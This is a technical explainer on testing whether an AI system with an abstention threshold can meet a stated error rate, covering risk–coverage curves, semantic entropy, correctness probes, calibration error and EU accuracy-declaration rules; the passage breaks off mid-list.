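# Testing Whether an AI System Can Operate at a Stated Error Rate

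## What a stated risk level promises, and why low ones matter

In selective prediction, a model answers some of the cases it receives and withholds an answer on the rest. The idea goes back to pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting doubtful inputs and related a recogniser's error rate to its rejection rate. Selective prediction now matters for large language models because they mix correct answers with fluent false ones (hallucinations), and an operator who cannot stop a model from producing false answers may still be able to withhold many of them.

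Operators of such systems often want to state a limit on errors, for example that at most 1% of the answers are wrong. This statement leaves several things unspecified, and some of them can change the error rate it allows by a factor of three or more.

### One question, from arrival to answer

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's language-model assistant whether a patient can take two drugs together. After the model writes an answer, a separate step attaches an uncertainty score, a single number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. To compute this score, engineers can, for example, average how improbable each word of the answer was under the model, run the model on the same question several times and measure how far the answers differ in meaning, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right.

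The system compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.20 and the answer scores 0.12, the nurse sees the answer. If it scores 0.31, the system abstains and the question goes to a pharmacist. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, write the rule in one line, where u(x) is the score for question x and τ is the threshold:

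answer if u(x) ≤ τ, otherwise abstain

A *selective system* consists of a model, a score and a threshold. The threshold determines which answers are released but doesn't improve them. A stated error rate therefore applies only to that combination of model, score and threshold. An operator who replaces the model with a newer version but keeps the old threshold has a different system with an unknown error rate.

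Two quantities describe how the system behaves:

coverage = answers given ÷ cases received

selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

If the assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 300 and gets 3 of those wrong, its coverage is 30% and its selective risk is 1%. The other 700 questions do not affect selective risk, however badly the model would have done on them. Formally, coverage is P(u(x) ≤ τ) and selective risk is P(wrong | u(x) ≤ τ). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines selective risk more generally as the average loss on accepted answers, where different errors can have different losses. When every error has a loss of 1 and every right answer has a loss of 0, this average is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

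The *target risk*, α, is the highest selective risk that the operator says is acceptable. The natural aim is then to answer as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk at or below α. Coverage matters because a system that abstains on everything gives no wrong answers but is useless. The risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves, shows how much coverage the system must give up to meet a given α.

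### What the claim has to fix

Someone has to decide what counts as an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) discusses software that reads invoices and bank statements, which is commonly evaluated by the share of characters or words it gets wrong. That measure treats a misread letter in a paragraph much like a change from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00, although only the second is likely to cause a wrong payment. Lonkar proposes that the operator decide which errors are critical, and how many of them are acceptable, before anyone looks at the test results. The paper is a framework and reports no experiments, but the advice hardly needs them, because an operator who can adjust the definition after seeing the results will tend to choose one that lets the system pass.

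Errors are harder to define for language models. Phillips and colleagues used only short factual answers, which a grader can compare with a reference answer, and they note that defining errors is harder in long or open-ended text. The hospital would have to decide, for instance, whether "yes, these two are safe together" is wrong when it is true only below a certain dose.

The unit of counting matters nearly as much. If errors are independent, an invoice reader that gets 1% of fields wrong will make at least one error on about 18% of 20-field invoices (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real errors probably cluster on bad scans, which would lower that figure, but an accounts department that takes "1%" to mean 1% of invoices is still likely to badly underestimate how many contain errors.

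An error rate must also be stated for a particular population of cases. An assistant that errs on 1% of examination questions may do much worse on the questions nurses type during a night shift, and the second rate can't be calculated from the first. Lonkar makes the same distinction for documents: public datasets are useful for reproducibility and for diagnosing components, but estimating performance on the real workload requires the organisation's own documents.

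Then there is the denominator. "1% of answers given" and "1% of all cases" sound alike, and at full coverage they are the same number. At lower coverage they separate, because

wrong answers per case received = coverage × selective risk

At 30% coverage, a system answers 300 of every 1,000 questions. Limiting errors to 1% of answers allows 3 wrong answers, while limiting them to 1% of all questions allows 10, so a nurse who receives an answer faces up to a 3.3% chance that it is wrong. As coverage falls, the second limit allows a larger share of answers to be wrong, reaching 10% at 10% coverage and 100% at 1% coverage.

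An operator can also lower the per-case rate without making the answers any better. If the assistant withheld half of its answers at random, its wrong answers per case received would halve, but its selective risk would on average stay the same. The per-case rate is useful for estimating the total harm from a service, but selective risk is more relevant to someone reading an answer. From here on, a target risk of 1% means 1% of the answers given.

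Finally, the claim needs to state how sure the operator is that the true error rate meets the target, because the operator has seen only a sample. Even a test with no errors leaves some room for a true rate above zero. Instead of "99% accurate", the hospital could make a longer claim that someone else could check. It might say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the assistant's answers to drug-interaction questions from the hospital's own wards contradict the hospital's prescribing guide or leave out a warning that the guide contains. It would add that the assistant answers about 30% of the questions it receives.

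### Why the low end decides whether to deploy

A threshold is meant to save reviewers time. If a pharmacist reads every answer before the nurse sees it, the assistant may still help with drafting, but the threshold has saved no reviews. It saves time only when accepted answers go out unread, and selective risk measures the error rate among those answers. A reviewer can still catch errors among the 700 abstentions, but nobody checks the 300 accepted answers before someone acts on them.

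Volume then multiplies whatever rate remains. A public health information service that receives 100,000 questions a day and answers 30% of them gives 30,000 answers a day:

| Selective risk | Wrong answers a day | Right answers for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 | 19 |
| 1% | 300 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 999 |

A staff member who reads 20 of these answers a day would see a wrong one about once a day at a 5% error rate, once in five days at 1%, and once in fifty days at 0.1%. At the lower rates, users have little reason to stay on guard. The operator can't count on them to notice if the rate doubles, so the evidence has to come from deliberate testing.

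Research on language models often uses much higher error rates than these. Phillips and colleagues argue that uncertainty scores should be judged by whether they let a system work at low target error rates, but the targets in their own experiments run from 5% to 30%. They say they went no lower because the questions were hard for the small models they used. For one model, they call error rates of 15% or less the "high-trust" region. At 15%, the health service above would give 4,500 wrong answers a day. Good results across this range are not evidence that a score works at 1%.

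People also make mistakes, which raises the question of whether 1% is too strict. Lonkar notes that human review takes resources and is fallible, and wants evaluators to record separately the machine errors that reviewers catch, the ones they miss, and the correct outputs they needlessly change. If the hospital's pharmacists were wrong on 2% of the 700 questions passed to them, they would add 14 errors to the assistant's 3. The service as a whole would then be wrong on 1.7% of cases, with most of the errors made by the pharmacists. But this wouldn't show that the assistant is more accurate than the pharmacists, because it answers the questions that look easy and passes on the hard ones. Its 1% should be compared with the pharmacists' error rate on the same 300 questions it answered, which may be well below 2%.

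### Deriving a target from costs

A target of 1% is often just a round number. Chow's rule gives a way to derive one. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an abstention costs C_abstain and a wrong answer costs C_wrong. If the chance that a particular answer is wrong is e, giving it has an expected cost of e × C_wrong, so answering is the cheaper course when

e < C_abstain ÷ C_wrong

We call the ratio on the right c. If an abstention takes five minutes of a pharmacist's time and a wrong answer takes 500 minutes to correct, c is 0.01, and the assistant should answer only when the chance of error is below 1%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with c = 0.2, where the rule predicts a class only if its probability exceeds 0.8. The paper notes that once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it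 is 0.88 or 0.96. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing only which side of the threshold each case falls on.

Chow's limit c applies to each answer separately, whereas selective risk is an average over all the answers given, most of them safer than the riskiest one accepted. It is therefore a mistake to use c as the target risk. Franc and colleagues show that the best strategy for a target risk of α accepts cases up to an error probability of α + b, where b is zero or more and depends on how risk is distributed across the population.

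A simple population shows how much this matters. Let the chance of error run evenly from 0 to 10% across incoming cases, and let the score rank the cases perfectly. With c = 1%, Chow's rule answers the safest tenth of the cases, and their average chance of error is 0.5%. An operator who instead asks for an *average* of 1% can admit everything up to 2%, which doubles coverage to a fifth. Now count the cost per 1,000 cases, with an abstention at 1 unit and a wrong answer at 100:

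- Abstaining on everything costs 1,000.
- Chow's rule gives 100 answers with half an error among them on average, which costs 50, and 900 abstentions, for a total of 950.
- An average target of 1% gives 200 answers with 2 errors, which costs 200, and 800 abstentions, for a total of 1,000.

The last operator does no better than with no system, because the losses on cases with a risk between 1% and 2% cancel the gains on the safer ones. The same is true whenever selective risk equals the cost ratio c, since an average answer then costs as much as an average abstention. The cost ratio is therefore the break-even point, and a useful target must be below it. In this population, the costs imply a target of 0.5%.

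The calculation assumes that someone knows the true chance of error for each case, but in practice a score only approximates it. An operator without reliable probabilities can still use c as a ceiling and set α some way below it.

A scoring rule for examinations leads to the same place by a different route. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models should state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

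p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The charge is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.99 it is 99. In Chow's terms, an abstention at t = 0.99 forgoes 1 point compared with a right answer and a wrong answer forgoes 100, so c is again 0.01.

Under this rule at t = 0.99, the assistant's 300 answers earn 297 points for the right ones and lose 3 × 99 = 297 points for the wrong ones, so the total is again zero, the break-even point. Anyone who thinks one wrong answer cancels the benefit of 99 right ones should want a selective risk below 1%.

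Examiners have long used penalties of this kind. The paper lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. Most tests of language models have no such penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper give no credit for admitting ignorance, which corresponds to t = 0, where a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Leaderboard accuracy on such tests describes a system that answers every question, so it is weak evidence about the same model when it abstains below a confidence threshold.

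The paper also concedes that matching a penalty to real harm is impractical, because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. This is a serious difficulty for a benchmark meant to serve everyone, but less so for a single hospital, which has one application and a known group of users. The hospital's costs may still not share a unit, since pharmacists' time is measured in minutes and injury to a patient is not. Franc and colleagues give mismatched units as a reason for stating a target risk directly instead of a cost. They also prove that the cost-based and target-based formulations have the same form of optimal strategy, which accepts the cases whose chance of error is below some limit. A hospital that does not want to assign a cost to an injury can therefore still run the same kind of system, provided it is willing to defend its α on other grounds.

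### The duty to declare accuracy in the European Union

For some systems, a stated accuracy level will also have legal weight. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which covers AI for listed uses, such as certain biometric systems, and AI built into certain regulated products. Article 15(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, according to the Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must give the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and users can expect, known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people.

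Neither article sets a maximum error rate, chooses a metric, or mentions coverage or selective risk. Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider might therefore declare 92% accuracy over all cases for a system that its customer will run at 30% coverage, and the customer would learn very little about the accuracy of the answers the system gives in use. Arguably, such a figure is not the accuracy that "can be expected" under Article 13, since the customer should expect the error rate of the system as used. A careful provider would state selective risk and coverage together.

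As of October 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, sets new dates for the chapter of the Act that contains both articles. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The recitals published by the Council of the EU refer to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance.

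A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The Commission may also limit some requirements for Annex I products where existing product law gives equivalent protection. In the meantime, a buyer will usually have to obtain a usable accuracy statement by contract.

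### Two ways for the claim to fail

In one experiment by Phillips and colleagues, a system failed at low error targets in two ways. They tested Ministral 8B, a small language model, on biomedical questions and scored its confidence by how concentrated the distribution of its possible outputs was. No threshold on these scores brought the error rate down to 15% while letting the model answer more than a trivial share of the questions. When the researchers tuned thresholds to meet strict targets on held-out labelled questions, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above those targets.

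In that experiment the first failure caused the second, but the second can also occur alone. A model and its score may be good enough to reach a 1% error rate at some threshold, while the operator, working from a few hundred labelled cases, picks a threshold that lets through 2%. Improving the score does not prevent this kind of error, which can happen whenever the threshold is chosen on too little data or on the wrong population. Changing the threshold, in turn, does not fix a score that places confident errors among the confident right answers. Anyone judging a claimed error rate therefore needs to check whether any threshold reaches the target at a useful coverage, and whether the threshold the operator chose does so.

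## Measuring how much a system can answer at the target error rate

The model and its score determine whether any threshold reaches the target error rate at a useful coverage. An evaluator can check this before anyone chooses a threshold by trying every possible threshold on the same set of labelled test answers. Plotting the error rate against coverage for each threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

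### Drawing the curve

The evaluator starts with a list of test cases. Each has the model's answer, its uncertainty score and a grader's verdict of right or wrong. The list must include the answers that a strict threshold would have withheld. Three steps turn it into a curve:

1. Sort the cases from the most confident to the least confident.
2. Move down the list one case at a time. After k of the N cases, coverage is k ÷ N, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers so far divided by k.
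3. Plot selective risk against coverage.

If the first three answers are right, the fourth wrong and the fifth right, selective risk is 0%, 0%, 0%, 25% and then 20% as each answer is added. The curve can therefore fall as well as rise. At full coverage it equals the model's overall error rate, because every answer is counted, whatever the order.

Each point corresponds to a threshold set just past the last case included, so one set of labelled answers is enough to examine every threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) varies the threshold this way to compare six language models on scientific claims and questions, without retraining them.

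*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage rises in steps of 1/N only if no two cases share a score. If 40 answers have the same score, a threshold lets through all 40 or none, so the curve should jump from the point before the group to the point after it. Sorting software will still put the tied answers in some order, and if the correct ones happen to come first, the plotted curve dips to error rates that no threshold can produce.

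An operator can reach the points in between by accepting tied cases at random. Franc and colleagues show that the best possible rule sometimes has to accept cases exactly at its limit with a fixed probability. In a hospital, this could mean that two nurses ask questions with identical scores and only one gets an answer.

All the scores on the list should also come from the same system. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) pools test results from five training runs, each with its own rescaling of the confidence values. It warns that the area under the pooled curve can differ noticeably from the average area across the five runs.

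### Reading coverage at the target

To find coverage at target risk, the evaluator draws a horizontal line at α and takes the right-most point of the curve on or below it. The curve may cross the line several times, and this point gives the largest coverage that meets the target. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) reports this number alongside the area under the curve, because the area averages over all thresholds while an operator with a fixed risk tolerance will use only one.

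Some papers fix the coverage instead and report the error rate there. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, scored a model's answers to school mathematics problems by the model's uncertainty about each successive word. Accuracy rose from 84.4% on all the problems to 93.2% on the more confident half. The selective risk at 50% coverage was therefore 6.8%, less than half the original error rate. For an operator with a 1% target, this shows that 50% coverage is too much, but not whether the system could answer 20% of the problems at that error rate, or none.

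The curve is least reliable at its left end, which is where low targets usually lead. The curve in the Pap smear paper begins at a coverage of 1/n, which is a single case, so the selective risk there is either 0% or 100%. The next few points will usually show no errors even if the system isn't very accurate. Suppose the target is 1% but the true error rate among the most confident answers is 3%. The probability that the first 20 answers are all right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. For 50 answers it is 22%, and for 100 it is still 5%. On a test set of 1,000 cases, 2% coverage is 20 answers, so this system would show no errors at that coverage about half the time.

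Bad luck can also distort the curve. A point with fewer than 100 answers meets a 1% target only if it contains no errors. One wrong answer among the first 30 raises selective risk to at least 3.3% when it appears, and the observed rate can't return to 1% until the system has given 100 answers.

A reported coverage should therefore come with the number of answers and errors it is based on. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) considers only thresholds that release at least 20 answers. That minimum is sensible for the paper's targets of 5% and above, but 20 answers are far too few to test a 1% error rate.

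Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn in *When should we trust the annotation?* that a threshold that just meets the target on held-out data can miss it on new data. They use "coverage at target risk" for the coverage left after the threshold includes a margin for chance. Coverage read directly from the curve will usually be higher. From here on, the phrase means that direct reading, which describes what the score achieved on the test cases but does not guarantee the same result on future ones.

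### Two scores on the same 1,000 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Two uncertainty scores sort the same answers into groups, and the order within each group is random:

| Score | Most confident group | Middle group | Least confident group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 answers, 15 wrong | 300 answers, 45 wrong | 200 answers, 140 wrong |
| B | 300 answers, 0 wrong | 500 answers, 100 wrong | 200 answers, 100 wrong |

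With score A, the error rate in the top group is 15 ÷ 500, or 3%. Because the order within the group is random, a stricter threshold that keeps only 100 of the 500 answers would still keep 3 wrong ones on average, or 3%. The curve is flat at 3% up to 50% coverage and then rises. No threshold brings the error rate down to 1% unless chance puts a run of right answers at the top of the ranking.

Score B puts no errors in its top group, so the system can answer 300 questions with a selective risk of zero and still has room for a few errors. One answer in five in the middle group is wrong. If the system takes x answers from that group, it reaches the 1% target when

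0.2x ÷ (300 + x) = 0.01

which gives x ≈ 16. Coverage at a 1% target is therefore about 316 in 1,000, or 32%.

At a 5% target the order reverses. With score A, the system can take all 500 answers in the top group and then x more from the middle group, where 15% are wrong:

(15 + 0.15x) ÷ (500 + x) = 0.05

Here x is 100, so the system answers 600 questions with 30 errors. With score B, the same calculation gives 400 answers with 20 errors. Repeating it for other targets gives:

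| Target risk | Coverage with score A | Coverage with score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 32% |
| 3% | 50% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 83% | 60% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

Score B is better for targets below 3%, and score A is better from 3% until the two meet at 20%. An evaluator who tested only targets between 5% and 30%, the range Phillips and colleagues used, would choose score A. If an operator then deployed score A at a 1% target, the system would answer no questions.

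### How much a perfect score could answer

A coverage of 32% is hard to judge without knowing what was possible. Kotte gives a limit that applies to any score. If the model's error rate over all cases is μ and the target α is lower, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of the cases. The reasoning is short. A perfect score would rank every right answer ahead of every wrong one. The system would then give all the right answers, a share 1 − μ of the cases, and could add wrong ones until they made up a share α of what it gave. Its coverage would be (1 − μ) ÷ (1 − α), and the formula above is what remains.

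In the example μ is 20%, so a perfect score would allow 81% coverage at a 1% target and 84% at 5%. Score B allows only 32% at the 1% target, entirely because of how it ranks the answers. A better score for the same model could in principle close this gap. If coverage were already close to the limit, only a more accurate model would help.

The limit changes little as the target becomes stricter. In Kotte's tests on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, an answer counted as wrong unless it matched the reference exactly. The error rate averaged 44.1% over five models. By the formula, a perfect score would allow 62% coverage at a 10% target and 56% at 1%. Low targets are hard to meet mainly because real scores rank some wrong answers near the top of the list.

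### Confident errors and the risk floor

Score A has a risk floor of 3%, the lowest error rate it can reach. The floor comes from *confident errors*, wrong answers that score as well as the most reliable right answers. Tightening the threshold removes right and wrong answers from the top group at the same rate, so coverage shrinks while the error rate stays at 3%.

Score A is in some ways better at detecting errors, since it puts 140 of the 200 wrong answers in the least confident fifth, while score B puts 100 there. But the floor depends on the 15 wrong answers to which score A gives high confidence, because these remain when the threshold is strict.

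Confident errors tend to appear when a score measures something other than the chance that the answer is wrong. Jürgens and colleagues studied software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. It first predicts a "fingerprint", a list of the substructures a molecule contains, and then ranks known molecules by how well they match. Using uncertainty about the fingerprint to decide which identifications to withhold worked only slightly better than withholding at random. Uncertainty computed from the ranking of candidate molecules worked much better. When a fingerprint fits several similar molecules about equally well, low uncertainty about the fingerprint has little bearing on whether the top-ranked molecule is correct.

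*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found a similar mismatch in language models. One of its scores estimated whether a question could be answered at all. Right and wrong answers to answerable questions had largely overlapping scores, so a threshold on this score could not control wrong answers. For each model, the paper computed an upper confidence bound on the wrong-answer rate, a value that the true rate exceeds only with a small stated probability. The bounds were 0.56 and 0.61 for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and between 0.31 and 0.47 for models with 7 to 14 billion. With this score, no model tested could meet a limit on wrong answers below 31%. The score was still useful for identifying unanswerable questions, and the paper combines it with a second score for confidence in the answer.

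### Semantic entropy and the repeated wrong answer

One of the best-known uncertainty scores for language models has a floor that follows directly from how it works. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it receives the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

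1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten, with enough randomness in the model's choice of words for the answers to vary.
2. Cluster the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one cluster.
3. Take the entropy of the clusters, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each cluster. In the simplest version p is the share of the sampled answers that fall into the cluster.

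The paper's example is sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutation called KRAS G12C. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes, incorrectly, G12D. If six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. If all ten are G12C, there is one cluster with p = 1, and the entropy is zero.

If all ten name G12D, the entropy is also zero. The formula uses only the sizes of the clusters, so a model that repeats one wrong answer gets the same score as a model that repeats the right one, and that score indicates the highest possible confidence.

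Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it doesn't address models that are consistently wrong, for example because their training data contained a common misconception. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was on average better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the alternatives they tried, and they take this as evidence that arbitrary errors are a principal kind. They may well be right, but the error rate could still be high even on the answers the score ranks as most certain, because consistent errors remain among them after the arbitrary ones are removed.

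The floor is a hard one in the simple version because no threshold can separate questions whose ten answers all agree. Ten answers can divide into clusters in only 42 ways, so the score has at most 42 possible values. The lowest is zero, for unanimous answers, and the next is 0.33, for a split of nine to one. Questions with unanimous answers are therefore all tied at zero, and admitting half of them at random would leave their error rate unchanged.

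This error rate can be high. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked separately at questions for which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. They tested two models on TriviaQA and on a set of factual questions in Chinese. Their precision figures imply these error rates among the unanimous answers:

| Model | Chinese factual questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
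| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23% | 14% |

On these questions, no threshold on semantic entropy would have brought either model to a 10% error rate, let alone 1%. Ma and colleagues propose breaking the tie with the model's logits, the raw values it converts into probabilities when choosing each word. When comparing a right and a wrong answer from the tied group, their score ranked the right one as more confident 59% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is an improvement, but such weak separation probably still leaves many wrong answers among those ranked most confident.

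How often a model gives unanimous answers depends heavily on its training. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and grouped them by meaning. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. A different method of comparing meanings raised the figure to 79%, so the number of questions tied at full agreement also depends on the clustering method. Liu also compared models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. Other assistant models had lower shares, with 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model.

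On TruthfulQA, unanimity is weak evidence that an answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy from five samples per question and found an average of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The values within each group varied by more than the difference between the averages. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to invite models to repeat popular mistakes, so ordinary questions should produce fewer confident errors. An operator has to measure how many fewer for the model and questions in use.

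### Adding a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues tested whether a different kind of score could lower the floor. They used four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). They drew 1,000 questions from each set, using 700 for training, 150 for tuning thresholds and 150 for testing. Each model gave one answer, which another language model graded, and ten more varied answers for computing semantic entropy.

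Three of their scores depend on how concentrated the model's outputs are. The first is the average improbability of the answer's words, and the second is semantic entropy. The third comes from a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate, without sampling, whether semantic entropy will be high.

The researchers compared these with a *correctness probe*, another small classifier on the internal activations, which they trained on labelled examples to predict whether the model's answer would be right. It uses the activations from just before the model begins to answer, so a system could abstain without writing anything. They also combined the probe with each of the three entropy scores, using the training questions to set the weights.

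For Qwen on TriviaQA, many answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy at or near zero, so this measure did little to separate them. The correctness probe is a possible remedy because it gave the same answers a range of values, often worse for the wrong ones. The probe had learned from examples in which the model was wrong, so it could detect signs of error that agreement among samples cannot reveal.

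This mattered most in the failure described earlier, where no entropy score brought Ministral's error rate on the BioASQ questions down to 15% at a useful coverage. The model was right on 50.3% of these questions, so by Kotte's formula a perfect score would have let it answer 59% of them at a 15% target. The entropy scores fell short because they could not separate enough of the right answers from the confident errors. The scores that included the correctness probe reached lower minimum error rates, below 15%.

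The exact height of these floors is uncertain because the test set was small. At 20% coverage of 150 questions, the system gives 30 answers. Four wrong answers give an error rate of 13% and five give 17%, so one answer can determine whether the curve appears to drop below 15%. We can be more confident that a floor exists than about its height, because the unanimous wrong answers explain it and Ma and colleagues found the same thing in other models.

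It is less clear whether adding the probe helps in general. Two scores can be compared by the area between each one's risk–coverage curve and the curve of a perfect score. By this measure, adding the probe to average word improbability improved the result in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and adding it to the classifier that estimates semantic entropy did so in 11. Adding it to semantic entropy itself, the strongest single score on average, helped in only 7, and for Llama it made the result worse on all three question sets. Many of the differences are also smaller than the variation the researchers found when they resampled their test questions.

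On MedicalQA, the clearest exception, neither the probe nor its combination with semantic entropy reliably brought the realised error rates closer to their targets. For Ministral, the area measure (lower is better) rose from 0.161 with semantic entropy alone to 0.271 with the combination. The models answered only 17% to 23% of these questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that low accuracy makes the probe itself harder to calibrate. Low accuracy also meant that the 700 training questions gave the probe only about 120 to 160 correct answers to learn from.

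The researchers say that larger models may fail in other ways, and they don't know whether the findings extend to long answers or multi-step reasoning. The lower floor could still be well above 1%, a target they did not test.

The probe also needs labelled examples that resemble the questions it will be used on. Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar classifier, trained on 400 questions, and found that it was worse than semantic entropy on average and that its performance dropped when the questions came from a different set. Phillips and colleagues found that the probe did better for Qwen on TriviaQA and semantic entropy did better for Llama and Ministral, so which score is better seems to depend on the model. A hospital that trained a probe on examination questions would have to redraw the curve using questions from its own wards to check whether the floor was still low.

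## Checking calibration, and what calibration error leaves out

Evaluations of uncertainty scores often report a calibration error but omit the risk–coverage curve. A low calibration error means that the probabilities a model attaches to its answers are close, on average, to how often it is right. It doesn't show whether an operator can reach a 1% error rate by releasing only the answers the model is most confident in. A system with no calibration error may be unable to reach that rate at any coverage, and a system with a large one may reach it easily.

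### Calibrated probabilities and ECE

Suppose a system attaches to each answer a confidence s between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the answer is right. The confidence is *calibrated* if, for every value t,

P(right | s = t) = t

If a system is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Papers also use "calibration set" for the labelled cases on which an operator chooses a threshold. From here on, those cases are the *tuning set*, because choosing a threshold on them doesn't calibrate any probabilities.

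*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is perhaps the most widely used measure of calibration, according to Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. To compute it, an evaluator usually sorts the n answers into bins of similar confidence and takes

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are right and conf(b) is their average confidence. Take score A from the earlier example of 1,000 answers, and suppose its three groups come with these confidences:

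| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.065, and more than half of it comes from the 200 least confident answers. An operator with a low target error rate would never release those answers.

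### Zero calibration error and no usable threshold

An engineer could remove this error completely by giving each group a confidence equal to its accuracy. Doing the same for score B, which sorts the same 1,000 answers differently, gives:

| Score | Most confident group | Middle group | Least confident group | ECE | Coverage at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 answers at 0.97 | 300 at 0.85 | 200 at 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
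| B | 300 answers at 1.00 | 500 at 0.80 | 200 at 0.50 | 0 | 32% |

Both scores now have perfectly calibrated confidences, and only B can run at 1%. (To reach 32%, B has to accept a few tied answers from its middle group at random.)

Calibration helps the operator of score A in one respect, since the highest confidence, 0.97, shows that the error rate will not fall below 3%. ECE does not show this limit, because it measures only how closely the confidences match accuracy, not how high they go.

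*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which the forecast is the same for every input. The model in the example is right on 800 of the 1,000 questions, so a system that attached a confidence of 0.80 to every answer would have an ECE of zero. But those confidences couldn't be used to choose which questions to answer, since every threshold would release all the answers or none.

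### A large calibration error with a good ranking

Halving score B's calibrated confidences, to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, raises the ECE from zero to 0.40, which is terrible. The risk–coverage curve doesn't change, because the answers stay in the same order when sorted by confidence. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.45 now releases the same 300 answers, all correct, as they would have with a threshold of 0.99 before the halving.

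The same holds for any strictly increasing change to a score. Semantic entropy can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability and has no ECE until someone converts it to a probability, but its risk–coverage curve is still well defined. A bad ECE is a reason not to set the threshold as if the score were a probability, but it isn't a reason to reject the score for selective use.

### What recalibration can change

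Engineers often respond to a high ECE by recalibrating, which means fitting a function on labelled cases to correct the model's confidences. Whether this also helps a selective system depends on where the system's errors come from. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) proposes an error budget for identifying those sources.

They compare the system with the perfect score described earlier. If the model's overall accuracy is a, that score makes no errors up to a coverage of a, and at a higher coverage c its accuracy is a ÷ c. The gap at coverage c is this accuracy minus the accuracy that the real system achieves there. The budget limits the gap to the sum of five terms:

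gap(c) ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + sampling error + slack

- Bayes noise is uncertainty that the input cannot resolve. If a nurse leaves out the dose and the answer depends on it, no model can be reliably right.
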